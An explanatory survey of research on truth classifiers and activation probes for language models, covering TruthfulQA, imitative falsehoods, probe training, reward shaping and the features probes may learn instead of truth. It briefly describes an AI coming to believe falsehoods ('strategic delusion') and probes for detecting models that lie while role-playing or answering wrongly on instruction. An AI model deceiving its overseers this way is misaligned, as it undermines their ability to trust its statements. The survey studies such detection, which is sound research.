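# Can a truth classifier be built into a generative language model so that it favours true outputs?

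## Why does predicting text not favour true statements?

A generative language model, or generator for short, is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on generators. Developers make a generator by adjusting a neural network until it predicts an enormous amount of human writing well. That writing contains a lot of accurate information, but also superstition, fiction, honest mistakes and lies, and a generator can pick up all of it. People usually call a generator's output a hallucination when it is plausible but false or unsupported.

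Ordinary training does little to make a language model favour true statements. One proposed remedy is to add a truth classifier, a learned function that takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. If its scores are reasonably accurate, developers could use them to push the generator towards true statements.

### What the training objective measures

At every position in a training text the generator assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program looks up which token did come next and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was:

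loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 for the actual next token gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters (numbers, usually billions of them) to reduce the average loss over the whole training corpus. This is the only objective at this stage, called pre-training, and the loss formula has no term for whether the text is true.

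Say that a hundred training texts contain the words "If you break a mirror, you get", and that 70 of them go on with "bad luck" and 30 with "broken glass". Treat each continuation as a single token, and write q for the probability that the generator gives to "bad luck". Its average loss on these texts is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The derivative of the loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. An even split gives 0.69. A generator that put 90% on "broken glass" would have a loss of 1.64, so further training would move it back towards the superstition. People sometimes run generators with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time, and a misconception in 70% of the texts then appears in 100% of the answers.

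Frequency matters in real generators too. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on a factual question rises with the number of related documents in the corpus and falls when researchers remove those documents. But unlike this table of counts, a real generator also conditions on the kind of text it is reading. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues trained models on texts that contradicted one another and found that the models favoured claims from formal texts with few spelling errors. They traced this to a tendency to favour features associated with agreeing with most of the data. On the open web, this preference probably helps truth a little, but it would help false medical claims on a well-edited page just as much.

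Some evidence suggests that models mildly favour correct answers even when frequency gives no help. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematical texts where each problem appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. A model that only reproduced equal frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters preferred it 59.0% of the time, while models of 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. In larger models, when the false answers followed a rule the model could learn, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 below it, though it still exceeded the share of the particular false answer chosen. A popular misconception looks more like a learnable error than a random one, since the same wrong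 answer is repeated, so this result gives only limited reassurance that models won't simply reproduce the misconceptions in their training text.

Removing false statements from the training data wouldn't entirely solve the problem either. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive a statistical lower bound on hallucination that holds even when the data contain only facts.

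A generator may still have information about truth. Writers who get one thing wrong tend to get the next thing wrong too, so a model can lower its loss by inferring early on whether a text is reliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies this idea in a toy setting. Each training example makes two claims, either both accurate or both open to corruption, and a model can predict the second claim better if it has inferred from the first which kind of text it is in. A generator may therefore represent the difference between true and false quite well and still continue a superstitious text superstitiously, because that is the better prediction. The classifier proposal relies heavily on this possibility.

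### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built TruthfulQA, the best-known test of this problem, to catch generators repeating what people wrongly believe. They distinguished two causes of false answers. The first is that the model hasn't learned a task well enough, which more training would help fix. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643). The second is that the training text itself makes a false answer likely, as with the mirror. They called these answers imitative falsehoods, and a better predictor should produce more of them.

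The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. The authors wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. Under their strict standard of truth, a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because "No comment" meets that standard, they also scored whether answers were informative.

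The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The gap widened to 21% against 87% when answers had to be informative as well as true. Larger models were also less truthful. With the standard prompt, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% for GPT-3 at 350 million parameters to 20.4% at 175 billion. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest version's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

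Lin and colleagues filtered some of the questions against the largest GPT-3, which may partly explain why it did badly. On the 380 unfiltered questions, it scored slightly higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, although still lower than the smallest. But the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used in the filtering, showed a similar decline as model size increased. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these versions in every family, as one would expect if the original questions were hard because of the misconceptions and not because of odd phrasing. A later review, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), classifies the result as "Unwanted Imitation".

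Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that by January 2025 the downward trend no longer held, even for base models (generators that have had only pre-training), and that the most capable models now often scored highest. They released a version of the test in which a model picks between one correct and one incorrect answer. On that version, Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) measured 97.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97.72% for GPT-5, 97.34% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 84.68% for DeepSeek V3 in *KatotohananQA*. Guessing gives 50% on this version, whereas models in 2021 had to write their own answers, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 58% from that year.

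High scores on the test also need some discounting. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-option version was partly a response to this, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, still picked the right answer 68.9% of the time using only six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. Resisting popular myths is also not the same as knowing facts. On the hard factual questions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 got only about half right without search tools.

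Still, models did improve greatly. Lin, Chua and Evans found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) accounts for a good part of the gain. Post-training adds objectives other than imitation, so adding something to text prediction can make a generator more truthful. How much a learned truth score would help is an open question.

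### Truthful and honest

"Truthful" and "honest" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech, but a classifier can aim at one and miss the other. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give definitions that are easy to state, with S standing for any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

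A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that never states anything is trivially truthful and honest, which is the "No comment" problem again. "Believes" is an awkward word for a neural network, so the usual substitute is what the model represents internally as true.

Two generators could both answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If the first represents the superstition as true, its answer is honest but not truthful. If the second represents it as false but produces it anyway because the words are likely, its answer is neither honest nor truthful. A third generator could represent the superstition as true but correctly answer that nothing happens apart from the glass breaking, in which case its answer is truthful but not honest.

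Evans and colleagues recommend enforcing truthfulness rather than honesty, because people can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. Enforcing honesty also leaves a loophole they call "strategic delusion". If training favours a false statement and also penalises dishonesty, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the statement. It may also be unclear whose honesty to check when many AI systems work together, much as a company can mislead people through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be untrue.

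A classifier that learns from statements labelled true or false targets truthfulness. The labels describe the world, or at least the labellers' opinion of it, so an ideal classifier would reject the answers of the first two mirror generators and accept the third's. The target is less clear when the classifier is a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a text) instead of the text. The labels still describe the world, but what the probe detects may be closer to what the generator represents as true, which differs from what is true exactly when the generator is mistaken.

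### How to measure a classifier's mistakes

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories, here true and false. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a truth classifier scores 1,000 statements, of which 200 are false, and flags those it rates as probably false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 160 | 40 | 200 |
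| True statements | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The true positive rate is the share of false statements that the classifier flags, 160/200 or 80%. (A "positive" here is a falsehood, because that is what the classifier is looking for.) The false positive rate is the share of true statements that it wrongly flags, 80/800 or 10%. Two-thirds of the 240 flags are correct, but that share depends a lot on how common falsehoods are. With the same two rates and only 20 false statements in the thousand, the classifier would flag 16 falsehoods and 98 truths, so about six in seven flags would be mistakes.

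Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can make a classifier look better than it is. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to label TruthfulQA answers as true or false, and its verdicts on the largest GPT-3's answers matched human verdicts 96.2% of the time. But the human judges had marked most of those answers false, so a rule that called every answer false would have matched them 79.6% of the time.

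Both error rates depend on the threshold, because a stricter classifier catches more falsehoods but also wrongly flags more truths. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Namjoo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.715 for a classifier that uses the six surface features and doesn't see the question. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect answer from TruthfulQA, it scores the correct one higher 71.5% of the time.

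AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. A classifier that gave every true statement 0.52 and every false one 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC but terrible calibration. Its scores would be fine for picking the best of several answers, but nearly useless for weighing against other quantities, such as the generator's own probabilities.

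### Training on a reward

Pre-training requires text to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a score for each output. The generator writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward function gives each a number. The training algorithm then changes the parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so, and the cycle repeats. The reward can come from a fixed rule, from people, or from a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs. *TruthRL* (2025) applies this kind of training to truthfulness.

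If a perfect judge gives the mirror generator a reward of 1 for "broken glass" and 0 for "bad luck", the generator's average reward starts at 0.3. The average is highest when the generator puts all the probability on "broken glass", even though only 30 per cent of the training texts give that answer.

Real judges are imperfect, and a generator under strong pressure from an imperfect reward can drift into outputs that score well for bad reasons, or that hardly read as language. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the generator's output distribution p moves away from that of a reference model p₀, typically the generator as it was before this stage:

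objective = average reward − β · KL, where KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/p₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and developers choose β to set the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, the unchanged mirror generator scores 0.30. Moving it to 90% "broken glass" raises the score to 0.50, since the penalty takes about 0.40 off the reward of 0.9. At 100% the score is only 0.40, and the optimum is near 76%. The penalty thus protects against a bad judge, but it also prevents a good judge from removing all of the original superstition.

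The proposal is to replace that perfect judge with a learned truth score. Lin and colleagues argued in 2021 that training on objectives other than imitating the web held more promise than making models bigger, and Evans and colleagues list reinforcement learning on human judgements of truth among the techniques to try. Developers could add the score to the generator's training signal, for instance as part of the reward, or leave the generator unchanged and use the score to select among its outputs. Ten independent samples from the original mirror generator include at least one "broken glass" about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so a perfect classifier would nearly always have a true answer to choose. An actual classifier has to learn to distinguish true statements from false ones using examples labelled by people, and its mistakes would affect the final outputs under either method.

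## How is a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones?

Developers train a truth classifier on statements labelled true or false. The classifier reads either the text or a generator's activations, and a fitting procedure adjusts it until its scores match the labels. Developers then choose a threshold and test the classifier on new statements, preferably about new topics. Most of the difficulty is usually in the data rather than the fitting, because the classifier will use any difference between the true and false examples that helps it match the labels, even one unrelated to truth.

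### Collecting and labelling statements

The easiest way to make labelled statements is to fill templates from a database. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. The row for hydrogen gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false statement they took the value from another random row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"), and drew again if the two values matched. They added a sixth topic, scientific facts, by asking ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and the authors dropped the 48 that either questioned. The dataset has 6,084 statements in total.

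Random substitution can leave clues. If many cities in the table are Chinese but the false countries are drawn evenly from a list, a sentence ending in "China" will usually be true, and a classifier can learn that pattern instead of geography. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) avoided this by drawing each false country as often as it appeared in the true statements. They also left out cities that share a name. For a second set, on the meanings of Spanish words, a Spanish-speaking author deleted words with several good translations. They then made negated versions of both sets with "not" and added number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

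Labelling each statement with a template takes almost no effort, and the labels are nearly always right. The typical error is a true statement labelled false, for example because a word has a second meaning. A bigger problem is that templates cover only facts that fit in a table, and generative models mostly write about other things.

Human labellers can judge ordinary prose, but they are slow and expensive. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b, a generative model from Facebook, write 245 statements, which three people checked with web searches. The three agreed 97.8% of the time on average. Even so, they all marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer from a pair for each of 100 TruthfulQA questions, and the researcher disagreed with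 the official answer on 7 of them. Lin and colleagues suspect that lack of time explains some of the disagreement. Ambiguity and haste are probably the usual causes of human labelling errors.

A stronger language model can also label the statements, which takes much less labour. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had GPT-4 label their 245 statements without a search tool, and it matched the human labels 84.4% of the time. More recent projects let the labelling model look things up. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to check the facts in long generated texts. Searching doesn't help when a fact is true but poorly documented. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) counts claims labelled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinations, so a true but obscure claim can get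 the same label as a made-up one.

### Why labels belong to claims

A single token is neither true nor false, so the tokens a generator produces can't be labelled one by one. "Munich" is right in "Einstein went to school in Munich" but wrong in "Einstein was born in Munich" (he was born in Ulm). Unfinished sentences can't be labelled either. "Pluto is the smallest" could become a true statement or a false one, and Azaria and Mitchell report that GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

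For a short statement, researchers give the whole sentence one label and usually read the activations at its last word or full stop, when the network has processed everything before it. Longer texts mix true and false claims, so one label would be too coarse. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* labels entities, such as names and dates, in context and trains a probe that scores every token. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

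Suppose a text gives Einstein's date of birth as 14 March 1880, a year too late, and the probe assigns hallucination scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to the day, month and year. The date as a whole scores 0.9. Training the probe to move all three scores towards 1 would be a mistake, because the day and month are correct. The paper describes this as a general problem, since annotators often mark spans longer than the actual error.

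### Classifiers that read text

A classifier that reads only text must already contain the facts it needs, so developers usually start from a pre-trained language model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Lin and colleagues built their TruthfulQA judge, GPT-judge, from the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Each training example had a question, an answer and a true or false label. Lin and colleagues wrote about 6,900 of the answers as reference answers for the benchmark, and language models generated another 15,500, which people labelled. GPT-judge takes a question and an answer as input, and its score is the probability it assigns to the token "yes".

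The judge was trained on answers from all but one family of models, then tested on the family left out. It agreed with people on 90% of the answers from UnifiedQA, a family whose answers look very different from GPT-3's. Agreement fell to 79.8% when a prompt made GPT-3 write long answers, and the judge tended to reject answers that contained qualifications or indirect replies. For example, it marked as false an answer that named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then called that a joke and gave the Atlantic salmon instead.

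The judge also agreed with 89.5% of the verdicts on the human participant's answers, but calling every answer true would have scored 94%. Lin and colleagues intended the judge only for their 817 questions and trained every version on all of them, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how a text judge would do on new topics.

### Classifiers that read activations

A generator's network is a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the models that Azaria and Mitchell used, each list had 4,096 numbers. A probe takes one of these lists as its input. Since the generator computes the activations anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. However, developers need access to the generator's internals and must fit a new probe for each generator.

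The most common kind is the logistic probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this version:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector for the statement, μ is the average activation vector over the training statements, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a sum of 0 gives 0.5.

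Imagine a generator with only three activation numbers. For "The city of Paris is in France", h is (1.5, 0.4, 0.8), and the average μ is (0.5, 0.9, 0.3), so h − μ is (1.0, −0.5, 0.5). If the weights are currently (2.0, 1.0, −0.6), the sum is

2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × (−0.5) + (−0.6) × 0.5 = 1.2

and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the probe gives the statement a 77% probability of being true.

The label is "true", so the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. (If the label were "false", the loss would be −log 0.23, or 1.46.) To reduce the loss, the fitting program adds a multiple of (1 − 0.77) × (h − μ) to the weights. With a multiple of 1, the new weights are about (2.23, 0.88, −0.48) and the probability rises to 0.82. The program repeats this kind of adjustment over all the training statements until the average loss stops falling. Researchers often call the final w a truth direction, because moving an activation vector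 along it raises the probe's score.

Marks and Tegmark prefer a simpler probe that needs no repeated adjustment. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The difference θ then replaces w in the formula. This difference-of-means probe, called a mass-mean probe, can be a worse classifier than a logistic probe and still find a more meaningful direction. A made-up generator with two activation numbers shows how this can happen.

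| Statement | Activations |
|---|---|
| True, about cities | (3, 2) |
| True, about numbers | (−1, −2) |
| False, about cities | (1, 2) |
| False, about numbers | (−3, −2) |

Within each topic, the true statement differs from the false one by (2, 0). The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is also (2, 0). A classifier based on this direction uses only the first number, which also depends on the topic. With a threshold at zero, it gets two of the four statements wrong, which is no better than guessing. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels out the topic and classifies all four correctly.

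But suppose someone wants to change the activations so that the generator treats the false city statement as true. Adding the difference of means to (1, 2) gives (3, 2), which is exactly the true statement's activations. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1), which the logistic probe classifies as true but which matches no real statement. For test data similar to the training data, Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected formula that accounts for such interfering features.

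Developers also have to choose a layer, and a high score on the training topic is a poor guide to the best one. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But when tested on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. Probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones only in the middle layers.

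### Held-out topics and thresholds

Azaria and Mitchell built one of the first classifiers of this kind, a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Such a network can learn more complicated rules than a classifier that uses a single direction. For each of the six topics, they trained it on the other five and tested it on that one, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning which cities go with which countries.

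Average accuracy at the best of the five layers tested was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Meta's Llama 2 7B. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would give about 50%. Choosing the best layer by its test results inflates these figures slightly. Accuracy also varied by topic. With Llama 2, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the training text contains more about cities.

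The same network had an accuracy of only 54% when it read the representations of BERT, an older language model. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples also gave about 54%, so its activations contained information that its answers barely showed. The probability that OPT-6.7b gives to a sentence could not replace the classifier either. It gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", whereas the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62.

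The classifier did less well on the 245 statements that OPT-6.7b generated itself. With a threshold of 0.5, the best layer's accuracy was 64%, although its AUROC of 0.76 showed that it ranked statements better than it classified them at that threshold. The authors report that their classifier labelled about 70% of the statements true, while people had judged only 48.6% to be true. They used 30% of the statements to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88 for that layer, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

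A threshold that works for template sentences may be wrong for generated ones, so developers need some labelled examples of the text they want to check. One common rule is to pick the threshold with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which makes sense if both kinds of mistake are about equally bad. Azaria and Mitchell argue for a stricter threshold because they think it is better to delete a true sentence than to promote a false one.

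### Changing what a model treats as true

A classifier might do well on held-out topics because the generator represents truth, or because true statements share some other feature. Marks and Tegmark looked for stronger evidence by training probes on one kind of statement and testing them on very different ones. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on both statements and their opposites generally made probes transfer better.

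They also tested whether the probes simply detected probable text. Llama 2 70B gives true city statements a higher probability than false ones, but the reverse is true for negated statements, because "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did well on datasets where true statements were more probable, and worse than chance where they were less probable. Wording might also explain some of the transfer between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes training another classifier only on the wording of the first dataset, applying it unchanged to the second, and using its accuracy as the baseline instead of 50%.

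Marks and Tegmark then intervened in the network directly. They gave Llama 2 examples of statements about Spanish words, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then a new statement to label. While the model processed a false statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of that statement, scaled so that the probe's output for the average false statement would match its output for the average true one. For true statements, they subtracted the direction. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it did false ones.

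In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic direction from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. This fits the two-number example above, where the better classifier gave the worse intervention. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the difference-of-means direction scored 0.81 and 0.95 and the logistic direction scored 0.61 and 1.00.

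These results are good evidence that the model uses information along that direction when it labels statements, and doesn't merely store it. It is less certain that this information represents truth. A difference-of-means direction taken from probable and improbable text, without truth labels, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this, but part of the reason may be that true statements about Spanish words are much more probable than false ones. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", which is the distinction that matters most for superstitions about mirrors.

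### Recent probes

Researchers have since repeated this work on newer models, mostly with better results. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write true and false statements of four kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. They removed bad examples by hand and added ethical judgements from an existing dataset. On Llama 3.3 70B, logistic probes scored above 0.95 AUROC within each kind, and a probe trained on one kind transferred well to the others.

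*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction to city and Spanish statements on Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. The direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements in 15 models. Most uses need one threshold, though, and results with one threshold were weaker. The median true positive rate was 76% at a false positive rate of 5%, and 50% at 1%.

The choice of training data now seems to matter more than the formula. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a mix of correct answers and answers from models playing characters such as flat-earthers. On Llama 3.3 70B, a logistic probe trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish, much as probes were in 2023, reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Putting the same statements into a chat format raised it to about 0.9. The researchers then added statements about chemical symbols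 and questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, and labelled each answer by its factual correctness. With some further adjustments, the probe reached 0.98, and it never fell below 0.90 on Llama 3.3 or on Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

Classifiers score lower on harder material. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy of at least 80% on three natural-language benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used a network of the same shape as Azaria and Mitchell's and found an AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy exam questions but 0.61 for abstract algebra. Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalise much less well when checking a statement takes several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. For medical statements, *Investigating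 Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of text collection lowered probes' performance, while switching between formal and informal language had little effect.

A probe also depends on what the generator has learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, where probes trained on simple statements also worked on short question answering. This fits the toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, which memorised individual facts within a few training steps but learned to separate true from false only much later.

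A probe's accuracy doesn't depend only on the model's capability, however. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested a related kind of probe, which looks for lies by reading the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers) was 93% for Qwen3.5-27B but 73% for Kimi K2.6, a far larger model. All of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outside researchers cannot fit probes to the leading closed models, so there is little public evidence about how probes perform on them.

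## Does the classifier detect truth or something that often goes with it?

A classifier can score well on new statements without detecting truth, because it can learn any feature that fits the training labels. Suppose that common belief and truth agree on 980 of 1,000 statements. A classifier that perfectly detected common belief would be 98% accurate on them and about as accurate on new statements of the same kind. It would get every answer wrong on a test made up entirely of popular misconceptions.

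The usual machine learning example of a classifier learning the wrong feature involves cows and camels. If every training picture of a cow shows grass and every picture of a camel shows sand, the classifier may learn to recognise grass, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth is an especially hard case, because researchers can train only on statements they can label confidently. This rules out "France is hexagonal", claims about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment, and much disputed science. The true statements that remain are mostly also widely believed, easy to check online and written in the style of an encyclopaedia.

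Researchers can test for these alternatives by finding statements where they come apart from truth.

| What the classifier might detect | Statements that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| Words that belong together | Negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France" |
| Common belief | Popular misconceptions |
| Probable text | Questions in a context that makes the false answer more probable |
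| Style | True and false statements written in the same style |
| What the current character believes | Answers from a character with false beliefs |
| Obedience to instructions | Correct answers that break an instruction |
| What a reliable author would write | Errors that reliable authors share |

The test in the last row is hard to carry out because whoever labels the statements must know better than the reliable authors. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses. Many textbooks repeat it, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it isn't clearly true. They think researchers can rule out some of the alternatives with better data, but can't rule out all of them without losing the ability to label statements correctly.

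### Style and negation

Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, tried to detect truth from style alone. They described GPT-3's answers to TruthfulQA with 220 features, such as the number of different adjectives, and trained classifiers on only those features. Accuracy was between 69% and 79%, depending on the size of the GPT-3 model, and it usually changed by less than 5 percentage points when a classifier trained on answers from one size was tested on answers from another. When they trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and vice versa, accuracy fell from over 70% to 26.1% and 23.5%.

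The classifier may not detect much at all, although its results, good on one dataset and poor on another, look like those of a style detector. Of the largest model's 836 answers, 642 were false, so calling every answer false would be right 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier (75.6%). Calling every answer true would be right 23.2% of the time, very close to one of the two cross-dataset results. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier often gave only one label. Namjoo and colleagues' result with six surface features is better evidence that style can serve as a proxy for truth. Still, the correlations that Lee and colleagues measured suggest why a style detector might not transfer between datasets. True answers tended to have more adjectives on TruthfulQA, and more varied vocabulary and fewer numerals on OpenBookQA, though none of these correlations was stronger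 than about 0.16.

Negation is a stricter test because it reverses the truth of a sentence but changes little else. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. The probe was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts when trained on the other topics. Its accuracy fell to 37–41% on negated versions of some of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored negation would have been right on only about 18% of the negated sentences, so this one probably took some account of it, but not nearly enough.

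Adding negated examples to the training data helped less than one might expect. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements plus 550 negated statements about companies. The training data included the plain version of every negated fact in the test, yet the probes were right only 53–60% of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers may partly explain this, since they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60, whereas Poulis and colleagues' probes handled negation only in the middle layers. Researchers now seem able to mostly solve the problem of negation for simple sentences by using better layers and training on statements together with their opposites, although each such solution deals with only one row of the table.

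Another approach avoids labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one score is near 0, which prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe can satisfy both conditions by detecting the word "not". If it gives 0.99 to every plain sentence and 0.01 to every negated one, its loss is 0.0001, yet it will be wrong about half the time.

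Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly separated plain sentences from negated ones. At the last layer, they gave plain sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and their accuracy at telling true from false was 55%. They did this even after a normalisation step that Burns and colleagues had designed to hide the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Better normalisation might hide it, but logical consistency still wouldn't be enough to identify truth, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1.

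### Probability, characters and instructions

In ordinary conversations, a chat model's true answers are usually also its most probable answers. They match what the assistant normally says and comply with its training to be honest. Von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets that separate these features from truth.

To separate truth from probability, they made the model more likely to answer a question falsely by first showing it example questions with false answers and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers. To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they told the model to play someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so. To separate truth from obedience, they asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 and required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one was in square brackets,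 "[11]".

The researchers ran eight earlier probes on these sets, and every one failed at least one of the three tests. All eight were linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. A probe could easily learn to detect something other than truth from some of that data. For instance, if every false example follows an instruction to lie and every true example follows an instruction to be honest, a probe can fit the labels by detecting the instruction.

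Their main dataset had the same flaw at first, because each false answer came from a model told to play a character, such as a medieval physician, and each true answer came from a model told to be a helpful assistant. So they also placed both answers after the same character description, and many of the earlier probes did especially badly there. The new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained, partly on correct and incorrect answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three tests.

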